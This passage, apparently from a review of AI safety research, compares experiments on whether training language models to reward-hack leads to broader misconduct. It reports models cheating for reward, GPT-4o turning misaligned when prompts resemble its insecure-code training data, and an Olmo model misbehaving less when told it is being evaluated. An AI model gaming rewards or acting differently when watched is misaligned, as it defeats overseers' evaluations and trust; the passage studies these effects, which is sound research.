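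Golechha and colleagues expect varied hacks to cause more misconduct, because a model cannot memorize them all and must learn something more general. But Redwood's models trained on varied hacks showed less misconduct than the models trained on three. Perhaps models trained on varied hacks learn a general habit of pursuing rewards without learning malice, which would also fit Anthropic's model with 80 environments. However, these experiments also differed in the model, the prior knowledge and the amount of training, so they cannot isolate the effect of variety.

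Finally, the experiments tested for misconduct in different situations. Anthropic's 2026 simulations gave the model a task and ways to cheat on it, while several of the 2025 evaluations gave it nothing to gain by misbehaving. A reward-seeking model could therefore fail the simulations but pass those evaluations. Misconduct can also depend on whether the prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

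Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a hacking Olmo 32B model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically. The differences were small, and the researchers tried this on only two models.
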